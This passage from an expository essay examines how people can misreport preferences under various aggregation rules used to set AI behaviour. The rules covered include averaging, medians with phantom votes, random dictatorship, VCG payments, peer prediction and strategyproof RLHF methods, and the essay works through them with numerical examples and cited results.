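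Real judges may respond to trimming better than the theorem predicts. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) examined 29,383 scores from freestyle skiing, where judges rate each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the plain mean of five scores. After that, panels usually had six judges, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores. Under the plain mean, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.37 points more than other judges gave for the same run. Under trimming, the difference was 0.13 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

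This is encouraging but weak evidence. The fall of about two-thirds was not itself statistically significant in the full data. It was large and significant in men's finals, but the estimated bias hardly changed in women's finals. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores around the same time.

Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges may have become more careful to protect their reputations, since the published results mark which scores the organisers dropped. Anonymous participants in an AI consultation have no reputation to protect, so trimming might have less effect on them. Louis and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments, which give only limited support to the idea that trimming makes people more sincere.

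### Averaging preference vectors

Noothigattu and colleagues estimate a list of weights, called a preference vector, for each Moral Machine voter, rather than a single position on a scale. Their summary model is the mean of all 1.3 million vectors. The model's choice in every dilemma depends only on the direction of that mean, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

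*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this proposal with a simple model. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and all members of a group have the same preference vector, of length 1. The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree, from 0° if they agree on everything to 180° if they disagree on everything. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°.

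When everyone is sincere, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

(angle between the averaged vector and the majority's vector) / (angle between the two groups' vectors)

Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population and the groups' vectors are 90° apart. The average combines 0.7 of the majority's vector with 0.3 of the minority's at right angles to it, so it points arctan(0.3/0.7) ≈ 23° away from the majority. The minority wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputed cases. The same calculation for other angles gives:

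| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Angle between average and majority | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority thus has less influence on the average's direction than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Only the part of its vector at right angles to the majority's can turn the average. That part is the whole vector when the two are 90° apart, but only half its length at 150°. The remaining part then points against the majority's vector and shortens the average without turning it.

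If the groups report strategically, the minority can lose even this influence. When the groups' vectors are 90° apart, a minority that reports sincerely pushes the average sideways by 0.3. The majority can cancel this by reporting a vector tilted about 25° the other way, which pushes back by 0.7 × sin 25.4° ≈ 0.3. The average then points exactly where the majority wants it, and the minority wins none of the disputed cases.

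The majority can do this whatever the minority reports. The minority's sideways push can never exceed its share of the population, so the majority, with its larger share, can cancel that push and still have some push left in its own direction. The minority is too small to do the same. The minority has some protection on a scale from 0 to 1, where the mean cannot rise above 0.7 if 30% of people report 0, but there is no such limit when the reports are averaged to find a direction.

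Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the two groups' reports are in equilibrium. But an equilibrium without randomised reports does not always exist. With a 30% minority, one exists only if the groups' vectors are less than about 155° apart, and with a 45% minority the limit is about 125°. At wider angles, whatever the two groups report, one of them can gain by changing its report. A developer who repeatedly collected reports from two large, strongly opposed groups might then see the averaged model keep changing even though nobody's views had changed.

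These results depend on treating each group as a single player with a single vector. Feffer and colleagues use this assumption to show a basic limitation of averaging, and say they do not believe real groups are so uniform. They also say the problem would not simply disappear if views varied within groups, but their proofs do not cover that case. Among real voters, there may be no majority that agrees on one direction, and people who agree about pedestrians may disagree about age. The calculation for sincere voters still shows how averaging can weaken a minority's influence, but the prediction that the majority wins everything is not a forecast for 1.3 million different vectors.

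Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not collude, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Once the average points where the majority wants it, no one in the majority has a reason to change, and the minority is already shifting it as far as it can. This explains why the result would last, but not how thousands of separate people would work out how far to skew their answers.

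The model also lets people report a vector directly, whereas Moral Machine visitors only choose between pairs of outcomes and cannot control exactly which weights the software estimates. But the original proposal may be easier to exploit than the model in one respect. Feffer and colleagues fix every vector's length at 1, while in the estimation method of Noothigattu and colleagues, more consistent choices produce a longer vector, which counts for more in the mean. A voter who always spares pedestrians could therefore have more influence than one who weighs each case and chooses less consistently.

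El-Mhamdi and colleagues study the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors. Each voter in effect pulls on it with the same force however far away their report is, so longer vectors have no advantage. No minority bloc can move it arbitrarily far, but voters can still gain by misreporting. The proof suggests that they gain by shifting their reports towards the dimensions on which others are most divided. If many people did this, the reports would exaggerate the main conflict and hide what people think about everything else.

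RLHF labelers face a similar choice when a developer trains one model on all their comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes each labeler has their own reward function and examines when labeling according to it is their best strategy.

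## Rules that make sincere reporting the best strategy, and what they cost

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose among three or more outcomes without using chance or money, when people may hold any preferences. A developer who wants sincere reports can give up one of these conditions or accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. A further requirement, group-strategyproofness, is that no bloc can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Several rules that are safe against individuals do not meet it.

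### Majority votes between two options

Majority voting between two options is group-strategyproof. Everyone who would gain from a different result has already voted for the losing option, so they cannot help it by changing their votes. *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) characterises the group-strategyproof rules with two possible outcomes, under several definitions of the term.

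When a vote is between two options, somebody must choose those options. If staff narrow a dozen possible policies on medical advice down to two, participants can safely vote sincerely, but staff have already made most of the decision. Holding a series of two-way votes brings back the incentive to misreport. Suppose three people rank three policies, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. They vote first between A and B, and then between the winner and C. If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B and then loses to C, which the first person likes least. That person does better by voting for B in the first round, because B then beats C.

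A developer could instead hold a yes-or-no vote on each proposed principle. According to *Aggregation*, such votes are strategyproof if preferences are separable, meaning whether a person wants a principle does not depend on which others pass. Real preferences often aren't separable. For example, someone may want a chatbot to discuss drug doses only if another principle makes it add safety warnings. To decide how to vote on doses, that person has to guess how the vote on warnings will go.

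Even with separable preferences, a bloc can gain by trading votes. Suppose three people, each with a different favourite, vote on three principles. Each person gains 3 if their favourite passes and loses 1 for each other principle that passes. Sincere votes reject every principle by two to one. If two people agree to support each other's favourite, both principles pass, and each of the two ends up with 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 0. The third person loses 2. All three people would be better off if all three principles passed, so separate votes can also reject a package that everyone wants.

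### The median with fixed votes

If preferences are single-peaked, a developer can use the median of the reported peaks to set a single quantity. The five people in the earlier example have peaks at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85, so the median is 0.25. The person who wants 0.65 gets the same result from any report above 0.25, and a report below 0.25 would move the median further from 0.65.

Blocs cannot gain either. To raise the median, someone whose peak is at or below 0.25 would have to report a number above 0.25. The outcome would then be further above that person's peak, so they would lose by joining the bloc. The same argument applies to lowering the median.

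Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask people only for their peaks, treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome that everyone could improve on. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of people's reports combined with some fixed votes. The organiser sets these votes in advance, and there are fewer of them than participants. A developer can use them to tilt the outcome openly. With five participants, for example, four fixed votes at 0 make the median equal to the lowest peak, so whoever wants the strictest limit decides.

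Fixed votes can also make the median behave more like a mean. With five participants, a developer might place four fixed votes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The median of all nine numbers is then 0.40, close to the mean of the sincere reports, 0.39. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that no other placement of fixed votes keeps the result closer to the mean in the worst case.

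Plain averaging would also give 0.40 for the same five people if they all exaggerated as much as served their interests. In that equilibrium, the outcome equals the share of people who want a higher one. The rule with evenly spaced fixed votes reaches the same balance when people report sincerely. A developer who expects participants to exaggerate would therefore get the same outcome by switching to this rule, and would also learn that one person wants 0.15 and another 0.65.

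Adding evenly spaced votes before taking the median also protects minorities at the extremes. If 100 people want 1 and 99 want 0, the plain median is 1, while the median with the added votes is 100/199, or about 0.50. Freeman and colleagues prove that for dividing a budget between two projects, this is the only continuous strategyproof rule that treats people alike and gives each side its proportional share when everyone wants 0 or 1.

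No median reflects how much the issue matters to each person. Participants also have only a weak reason to be sincere, because most of them could report many other numbers without changing the result. People in laboratory experiments often report such numbers.

Taking the median guarantees that sincere reporting is the best strategy only if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot should answer medical questions fully or not at all, because half an answer misleads people. Their ideal is 1, a full answer, but they prefer 0.2 to 0.6. If the two middle reports among the other participants are 0.2 and 0.6, a sincere report of 1 produces a median of 0.6, while a false report of 0 produces the 0.2 they prefer.

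### Budgets and other linked quantities

Medians run into trouble when several quantities must add up to a fixed total, such as the shares of a budget or the weights on several criteria. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, give an example with three people and three projects:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
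| First proposal | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Second proposal | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Third proposal | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |

Scaling the medians to fit the budget brings back the incentive to misreport. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, five people want to divide a budget of 100 as (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so scaling gives (12.5, 12.5, 75). If the first person reports (35, 35, 30) instead, the medians are 10, 10 and 30, and scaling doubles them to (20, 20, 60), which is what that person wanted.

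Freeman and colleagues found a better repair, which they call a moving-phantom rule. Fixed votes are usually called phantoms. In these rules, the phantoms start at 0 and rise together until the medians add up to exactly 100%. One version places the phantoms for n participants at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, each capped at 100%, and raises t until that total is reached. For the three proposals in the table, t stops at one-sixth and each project gets a third of the budget. For the five people, t stops at 20% and the result happens to be (20, 20, 60), so the first person has nothing to gain by lying.

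Nobody else can gain by lying either, if people judge a budget by adding up the gaps between each project's actual share and the share they want. The proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. While the phantom votes stay where they are, a false report can only push medians away from what the person wants. The phantom votes then move so that the shares again add up to the whole budget. This may help the person, but by no more than the first step hurt them.

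The assumption about how people judge budgets is strong because it implies that a five-point shortfall on one criterion is as bad as a five-point excess on another, which someone who cares mainly about safety would reject. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that moving-phantom rules stop being strategyproof if preferences are merely single-peaked.

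Among moving-phantom rules, fairness also conflicts with efficiency. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if, whenever each person wants the whole budget to go to one project, every project gets a share equal to its share of supporters. They prove that no proportional moving-phantom rule is Pareto-optimal, so any such rule sometimes chooses a division when another would be better for some people and worse for nobody. The only Pareto-optimal rule in the family minimises total dissatisfaction, and if 100 people want everything to go to one project and 99 want everything to go to another, it gives the whole budget to the first. Freeman and colleagues could not find a strategyproof rule outside the family with similar basic properties. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) later constructed one, so the search for better compromises is still open.

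Two people acting together can manipulate the proportional version described above. Suppose the first two people in the table, who both support project 1, each ask for the entire budget to go to it. The rule then gives project 1 half the budget and the other two projects a quarter each. The total gap falls from 67 points to 50 for each of the two, and rises from 67 to 100 for the third person. If the first person had tried this alone, the result would have been (40, 20, 40) and their gap would have grown to 80.

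### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship makes sincere reporting the best strategy whatever people's preferences are. The developer draws one ballot at random, and that ballot alone decides the outcome, so naming anything but one's favourite can only make the result worse for oneself.

The drawback of letting one randomly drawn ballot decide is that the winner may have almost no support. With 1,000 participants, a principle that only one person wants has a one in a thousand chance of becoming the rule for everybody. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee that an option wins if it beats every other option in majority votes. A developer could draw a new ballot for each conversation, so that each view governs a share of conversations proportional to its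 support, but users would then get different treatment for the same request.

The developer would also have to ignore every ballot except the one drawn. If it set a rule by lottery but then trained a model on all the ballots, every ballot would affect the model's behaviour, and sincere reporting would no longer be guaranteed to be the best strategy. The other designs have the same limitation, because using the reports for a second purpose changes the aggregation rule.

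Blocs can gain under random dictatorship by agreeing on a compromise. Suppose two of n participants each value their own first choice at 1 and the other's first choice at 0, but both value a compromise at 0.8. If both are sincere, their two ballots give each of them an expected value of 1/n, because each gets 1 if their own ballot is drawn and 0 if the other's is. If both name the compromise, the two ballots give each of them 2 × 0.8/n = 1.6/n.

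The agreement is fragile, however. A person who breaks it and names their true favourite while the other keeps to it gets 1/n + 0.8/n = 1.8/n. With secret ballots, neither could check what the other did, so the bloc would depend on trust. The bloc's influence is also limited to its share of the ballots, so thirty people among 1,000 control 3% of the probability, whatever they write.

This kind of misreporting isn't obviously harmful, because it moves the result towards an option both people find acceptable. But it would mislead a developer who read the ballots as a record of what people most want.

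### Charging for influence

Economists usually solve incentive problems with money. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a general method, in which participants state how much each outcome is worth to them. The organiser chooses the outcome ω* with the highest total and charges each participant for the loss that their participation causes the others. If b_j(ω) is the value that person j states for outcome ω, then *Aggregation* gives person i's payment as

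p_i = max_ω Σ_{j≠i} b_j(ω) − Σ_{j≠i} b_j(ω*)

The first term is the most value the others could have had without person i, and the second is the value they actually get. Suppose a strict content filter is worth $60 to Ann, while a loose one is worth $40 to Ben and $10 to Cara. The strict filter wins by $60 to $50. Ann pays $50 because, without her, the others would have had the loose filter, which is worth that much to them. Ben and Cara pay nothing.

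Ann wouldn't gain by stating a higher value, since her payment depends only on what the others state. Ben could win by stating $51, but he would then pay $50 for a filter worth $40 to him. More generally, each person's payoff is their own true value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' stated values for it, minus an amount they cannot affect. Stating the truth makes the organiser choose the outcome that maximises this sum.

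The method is very vulnerable to collusion. If Ben and Cara both state $100, the loose filter wins by $200 to $60, and neither pays anything, because the other's $100 alone would have beaten Ann's $60. *Aggregation* mentions this weakness and the danger of fake identities, since Ben could do the same thing by himself with a second account.

Money creates other difficulties when the subject is how an AI should behave. A rich person with a mild opinion can outbid a poor person with a strong one. People would also have to put a price on every possible outcome, and a dozen yes-or-no principles can form 4,096 different constitutions. Consultations normally pay people to take part, and many participants would probably refuse to pay for influence. Payments may suit hired labelers better, and researchers have designed payment schemes for RLHF.

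### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, which is useful when reports can't be checked against a true answer. It relies on a person's own opinion being evidence about what others think. For example, someone who finds a chatbot's answer insulting has some reason to expect that others will too.

In the simplest version, the organiser pays participants $1 each time their answer matches that of another participant chosen at random. Suppose there are two possible views, and people who hold either one expect a 70% chance that another participant shares it. If the others are sincere, a sincere answer earns 70 cents on average and a false one earns 30 cents. But someone who expects only 30% of people to share their view would earn more by giving the answer they expect from the majority.

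The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, corrects for this. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of participants will give each possible answer. An answer then earns the score

log(actual share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

If 30% of participants say that a chatbot should refuse a request, and the predictions for that answer average 20%, the answer scores log(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41. If the other 70% give an answer for which the predictions average 80%, that answer scores log(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives them. People should expect their own opinion to score well, because holding it gives them a reason to think it is more common than people who disagree would estimate. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

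These guarantees are weaker than strategyproofness. Sincerity is a best response only if other people are sincere too, and the proof assumes that participants would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. That assumption seems doubtful for people chosen because they see the world differently.

The guarantees also assume that people care only about the payment. This is plausible for many questions of belief, such as whether an answer contains a medical error, because participants have little reason to want a particular result. It is much less plausible for a demand about policy. In the matching example, a false answer costs 40 cents for every dollar of the payment. If someone values a false answer's effect on the policy at $5, the payment per match must exceed $12.50 to keep them sincere. Sincere participants would then earn $8.75 each on average, or $8,750 in total for a single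 question put to 1,000 people. The developer doesn't know how much each person values influence, and the people most tempted to lie need the largest payment to stay sincere.

In a large consultation, one answer may affect the policy so little that a payment of a few cents would be enough to make sincerity the best strategy. Blocs make this harder because their members can match each other's false answers. If a bloc makes up 10% of participants, the cost of joining in the lie falls from 40 to 26 cents per dollar. Once the bloc exceeds two-sevenths of participants, a member earns more by lying with the others than by answering sincerely while they lie, even if the policy is worth nothing to that member.

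Asking about beliefs doesn't always prevent strategic misreporting either. If participants know that a developer will ban whatever most people call harmful, they have a reason to call an answer harmful because they dislike it.

Early peer prediction methods required a fixed list of answers, but language models have made it possible to score free text. Lu and colleagues used language models for peer prediction in academic peer review in 2024. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ask a language model, which they call the expert, how likely another participant's answer is, first without and then with the text being scored. If A_s is the text being scored and A_t is the other participant's answer, the score is

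log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

A text scores well if reading it makes other people's answers easier to predict. False answers score poorly, and so do vague ones, because they provide little information. Qiu and colleagues prove that sincerity is an equilibrium when everyone shares the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. When priors differ, sincerity is still approximately a best response if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population.

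The participants in their experiments were AI models answering questions from 85 domains. The method worked even when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the models it scored. By contrast, a language model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Training on peer prediction scores also restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training.

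These results are encouraging for factual questions, but they don't carry over directly to people's opinions about how an AI should behave. The models had no stake in any policy, so they had no incentive that competed with the score. A sincere but unusual opinion may also not help much to predict what other people think, and would then receive a low score. If participants noticed this, they might write what a typical member of their group would write.

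### Relying on large numbers

A developer might hope that with thousands of participants, each report matters so little that no special rule is needed. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) develops a version of this argument for markets. Its standard requires sincere reporting to be approximately optimal in a large enough market for someone who treats prices as beyond their control. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) explains that sincerity has to be a good response to the general distribution of other people's reports, but doesn't have to be one to every possible combination of them.

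The standard is hard to meet in a market because a trader's report determines what that trader receives and pays. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, bidding less than the item is worth saves the winner money however many other people take part. In a consultation, everyone gets the same policy and no single report changes it much, so even plain averaging meets the standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, one person among 1,000 can move the mean by at most 0.001.

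Yet those small effects add up if everyone exaggerates. In the earlier example, where half the group wanted 0 and half wanted 0.5, exaggeration moved the mean from 0.25 to 0.5, however large the group was. A larger group reduces the reward and the penalty for lying equally, so the argument works only if people have some other reason to be sincere, such as a dislike of lying.

*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* also criticizes large-market guarantees for limiting each person's incentive to misreport separately and assuming that everyone is content with an approximately optimal strategy. It proposes a stricter standard, which requires a high probability that sincerity is a dominant strategy for everyone at once in a large market. Averaging is vulnerable to blocs regardless, since 50 people among 1,000 can together move the mean by up to 0.05.

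A developer cannot get an exact guarantee by assuming that participants know little about each other either. McLennan (2007) required only that sincerity be optimal for voters who regard everyone else's preferences as independent draws from a single distribution. Random dictatorship is still the only kind of rule that qualifies when there are three or more options and some further conditions hold.

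The designs compare as follows:

| Design | When sincerity is a best strategy | Main cost | What a bloc can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote between two options | Always | Someone must choose the two options | Nothing |
| Separate vote on each principle | Preferences are separable | May reject a package that everyone wants | Trade votes |
| Median with fixed votes | One quantity and single-peaked preferences | Ignores how much the issue matters to each person | Nothing |
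| Moving-phantom rules | Linked quantities, and people judge by total gaps | Cannot be both proportional and Pareto-optimal | Two people can gain under the proportional version |
| Random dictatorship | Always | An option with little support may win | Agree on a compromise, with influence limited to its share of ballots |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | People can price every outcome and pay | Favours the rich | Two people can win without paying |
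| Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum | Others are sincere, and the payment outweighs the value of influence | Expensive where people care about the policy | Match each other's false answers |
| Averaging in a large group | Approximately, for one person acting alone | Small exaggerations add up | Move the mean in proportion to its size |

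## Strategic labelers in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The rules in the previous section use rankings, numbers or budgets that participants state outright. RLHF labelers only choose between pairs of outputs, and the developer infers their values from those choices. A labeler has to skew many small choices to mislead the developer. A developer that wants a strategyproof method also has to allow for errors in its own estimates.

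*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan, Debmalya Mandal and Marta Kwiatkowska, analyses this situation mathematically. It shows how much damage one labeler can do, how much a complete remedy reduces the trained model's performance, and what a developer can achieve with a partial remedy.

### The model

In the model, each possible output has d numerical features, such as how detailed or cautious it is. Labeler i has a vector θᵢ of d weights and values an output with features φ at θᵢ·φ, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Each of the k labelers compares n pairs of outputs that the developer chose in advance. A sincere labeler's choices follow the usual reward-model formula, with the labeler's own value θᵢ·φ in place of a shared score.

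A strategic labeler picks a false vector and answers every comparison as someone with that vector would. The labeler wants the final model's outputs to be as valuable as possible under their true vector. The developer wants to maximize the average value across all labelers, which economists call social welfare.

As in the Moral Machine system, more consistent choices produce a longer estimated vector, so a labeler can exaggerate just by choosing more consistently than they sincerely would.

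### How one labeler can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two research methods designed for labelers who disagree, and find that a single labeler can manipulate either. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeler's vector and maximises a cautious estimate of the total value. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the value to the worst-off labeler.

Suppose one labeler cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Output a has 0.5 of each feature, and output b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With sincere labels, a wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins, which gives the first labeler 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of whoever gets least, because the labeler appears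 to get nothing from a.

A labeler can do far more damage by exploiting a feature that nobody cares about. To put the paper's example into numbers, suppose nine labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1/9. A tenth cares only about praise for a political party, with a weight of 1. The possible outputs are:

| | Accuracy | Praise for the party | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
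| Output b | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

With sincere labels, a wins by 0.99 to 0.1. If the tenth labeler instead answers as though they care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, b's apparent total rises to 0.995 and the developer trains the model to produce b. The true total then falls from 0.99 to 0.1, all of which goes to the tenth labeler. The less praise b contains, the closer the true total comes to zero, and the tenth labeler still gains.

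The false labels would be hard to spot. When comparing a with b, the nine sincere labelers choose a about 53% of the time, and the tenth chooses b about 73% of the time. To the developer, the tenth labeler would look like someone with a fairly strong preference for bullet points.

However, the example works only because the other nine care so little. If each gave accuracy a weight of 1, a's total would be 8.9, and a single labeler whose vector is limited to length 1 could not overturn it. The developer could block this particular lie by rescaling all the vectors to the same length, but that would ignore real differences in how much people care.

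### What full strategyproofness costs

The paper's main negative result is that any strategyproof training method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible social welfare, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

Suppose each of ten labelers has a favourite output that is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all ten. Training the model to produce the compromise gives the labelers an average value of 0.99, while training it to produce one labeler's favourite gives an average of 0.1.

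The proof turns elections into training problems with a single prompt. Each possible output has its own feature, so labelers' weights can express any ranking. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method applied to such problems acts as a strategyproof voting rule. If the method involves no randomness, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it either always follows the same labeler or can produce at most two outputs. Following one labeler fails in cases like the one above. A method limited to two outputs fails when every labeler's top two choices are other outputs, because the average value of what it produces is then close to zero.

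For methods that use chance, the proof relies on Gibbard's later theorem, which Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret as allowing only random mixtures of "dictatorial rules and duples". A duple chooses between two fixed options. One of those might be the compromise, so the proof uses many possible compromises. If there are 400, at least one has a probability of no more than 2/400, or 0.5%, of being selected by the duples. The proof makes that one everybody's second choice, so dictators never select it. With ten labelers, the average value is therefore at most 0.005 × 0.99 + 0.995 × 0.1, or about 0.104.

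This argument does not cover rules that consult one person without always adopting their favourite, which Gibbard's theorem also allows. For example, a developer could draw a labeler at random and flip a coin between that labeler's top two outputs. This rule is strategyproof and would select the compromise half the time. But if each labeler had two private favourites and ranked the compromise third, the rule would never select it. Similarly, a rule that chose at random from a labeler's top three or top ten outputs would never select the compromise if each labeler had three or ten private favourites.

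With 1,000 labelers, the bound falls to 0.1% of the optimum. But this bound describes the worst case, in which the labelers have nothing in common except a compromise that the method cannot safely choose.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, measures the loss from random dictatorship on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley dilemmas and chatbot answers. In theory the loss can be arbitrarily large, because a small group may feel very strongly about something most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited in all four datasets because disagreements rarely took that form. The paper also proves that a developer need not hold a lottery, because a single model that varies its answers at random can give every labeler the same average value as the lottery would, or come as close to it as the developer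 likes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, is strategyproof under certain conditions. Value must be linear in the features, labelers must always choose the output they prefer, and the model must face the same mix of choices in use as in training. The model must also choose at random, with probabilities fitted to the labels, instead of always giving the higher-scoring output. Under these conditions, a false label only makes the model more likely to choose an output the labeler likes less.

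This is consistent with the finding that reward learning follows a Borda count, which labelers can manipulate. The two results reflect a difference also found in voting, where a lottery based on Borda scores is strategyproof but electing the Borda winner is not. Developers usually train the model to score as highly as possible, which is closer to electing the winner.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that can do better than the 1/k bound if features meet an extra condition. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, which here means the vector that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has five steps:

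1. Estimate each labeler's vector from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region of vectors that are compatible with the answers. Its radius is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted probability of error.
3. Pick one vector from each region and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of candidate medians.
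4. Judge each policy, meaning each way of answering prompts, by its expected value under the least favourable candidate.
5. Choose the policy that does best on this test.

An example with three labelers shows what the median and the pessimism contribute:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on humour |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.23 |
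| Median | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Labeler 1 dislikes humour. If the developer used the mean, this labeler could answer as though their weight on humour were −1. That would lower the mean to −0.03, and the developer would train the model to avoid humour. The same answers would leave the median at 0.3.

The method's pessimism affects the result when estimates are poor. If each weight could be off by 0.4 in either direction, the median weight on humour could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, so the method keeps humour at a neutral level. Labeler 3, who likes humour, can gain by answering as though their weight were 1. This shifts the range of possible medians to between 0.2 and 1.0, and the method favours humour. Because labelers can sometimes gain by lying in this way, the method is only approximately strategyproof. In this case the lie also benefits the group, since the mean of the true weights is positive.

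The first guarantee limits what a labeler can gain by misreporting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here C is a constant and κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the possible policies. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler halves the bound if coverage stays the same.

The second guarantee limits how far social welfare falls below the optimum:

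C · √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The first term is meant to account for the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as labelers are added. The second accounts for estimation errors, and κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The paper gives the same bound for labelers who play any dominant strategy. Such labelers may exaggerate their weights but have no reason to reverse a weight's sign.

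### What the guarantees demand in practice

The number of comparisons needed is very large. The second term grows with the number of labelers, so if that number doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. With 100 labelers and 15 features (the number of features Wojtowicz and colleagues used for chatbot answers), each labeler would have to make 150,000 comparisons to bring k√(d/n) down to 1. Participants in OpenAI's collective alignment study each supplied rankings equivalent to 30 to 120 comparisons. The method might work better than its bounds suggest, but the bounds give no useful guarantee for a consultation of that size.

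Each labeler's comparisons also have to cover everything the model might do. If a labeler sees only polite answers, the developer can't learn from their choices how much they value politeness. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require good data only about the best policy, but limiting the gain from lying requires good data about every policy that a lie might produce, including policies the developer would never want to use.

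The paper's extra condition on features, the hyperrectangle assumption, is that the developer can set each feature independently, so the possible combinations form a box. Humor and detail probably meet this condition, but detail and brevity do not, because a chatbot cannot become both more detailed and much shorter. The assumption also excludes the ten-labeler example, where making one output more likely makes the others less likely.

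The method requires this condition because it turns training into a set of separate majority votes. The result for each feature depends only on whether the median labeler wants more or less of it, and a lie about one feature cannot affect another. As with separate votes on principles, a bloc can still gain by trading votes, because the guarantee covers only labelers acting alone.

The proof of the welfare guarantee also treats the median of many labelers' weights as close to their mean, which is not true if the weights are skewed. Suppose 70% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.23, so the best policy increases the feature, but the median is −0.1, so the method reduces it, however many labelers there are. Similarly, in the Pell Grant example, a majority mildly prefers to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

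### Charging groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of a single model, such as hospitals in the same city or departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward function. The provider maximises the total reported value, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

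Without payments, groups usually gain by reporting more polarised preferences than they have. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. With a standard penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model gives A 38% of the time if both groups report sincerely. If group 1 instead claims to value B at 0, the share of A rises to 50%, and the model's value to group 1 rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

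Sun and colleagues adapt Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments so that each group pays for the loss it causes the others, with the penalty taken into account. In this example, lying would raise group 1's payment from 0.03 to 0.12, an increase larger than its gain from the lie.

To calculate a group's payment, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without that group, which takes one extra training run per group. The provider can save money by using intermediate versions of the model instead, but it then loses the exact guarantee. Shorter extra runs keep the guarantee but may produce negative payments, which means the provider owes a group money.

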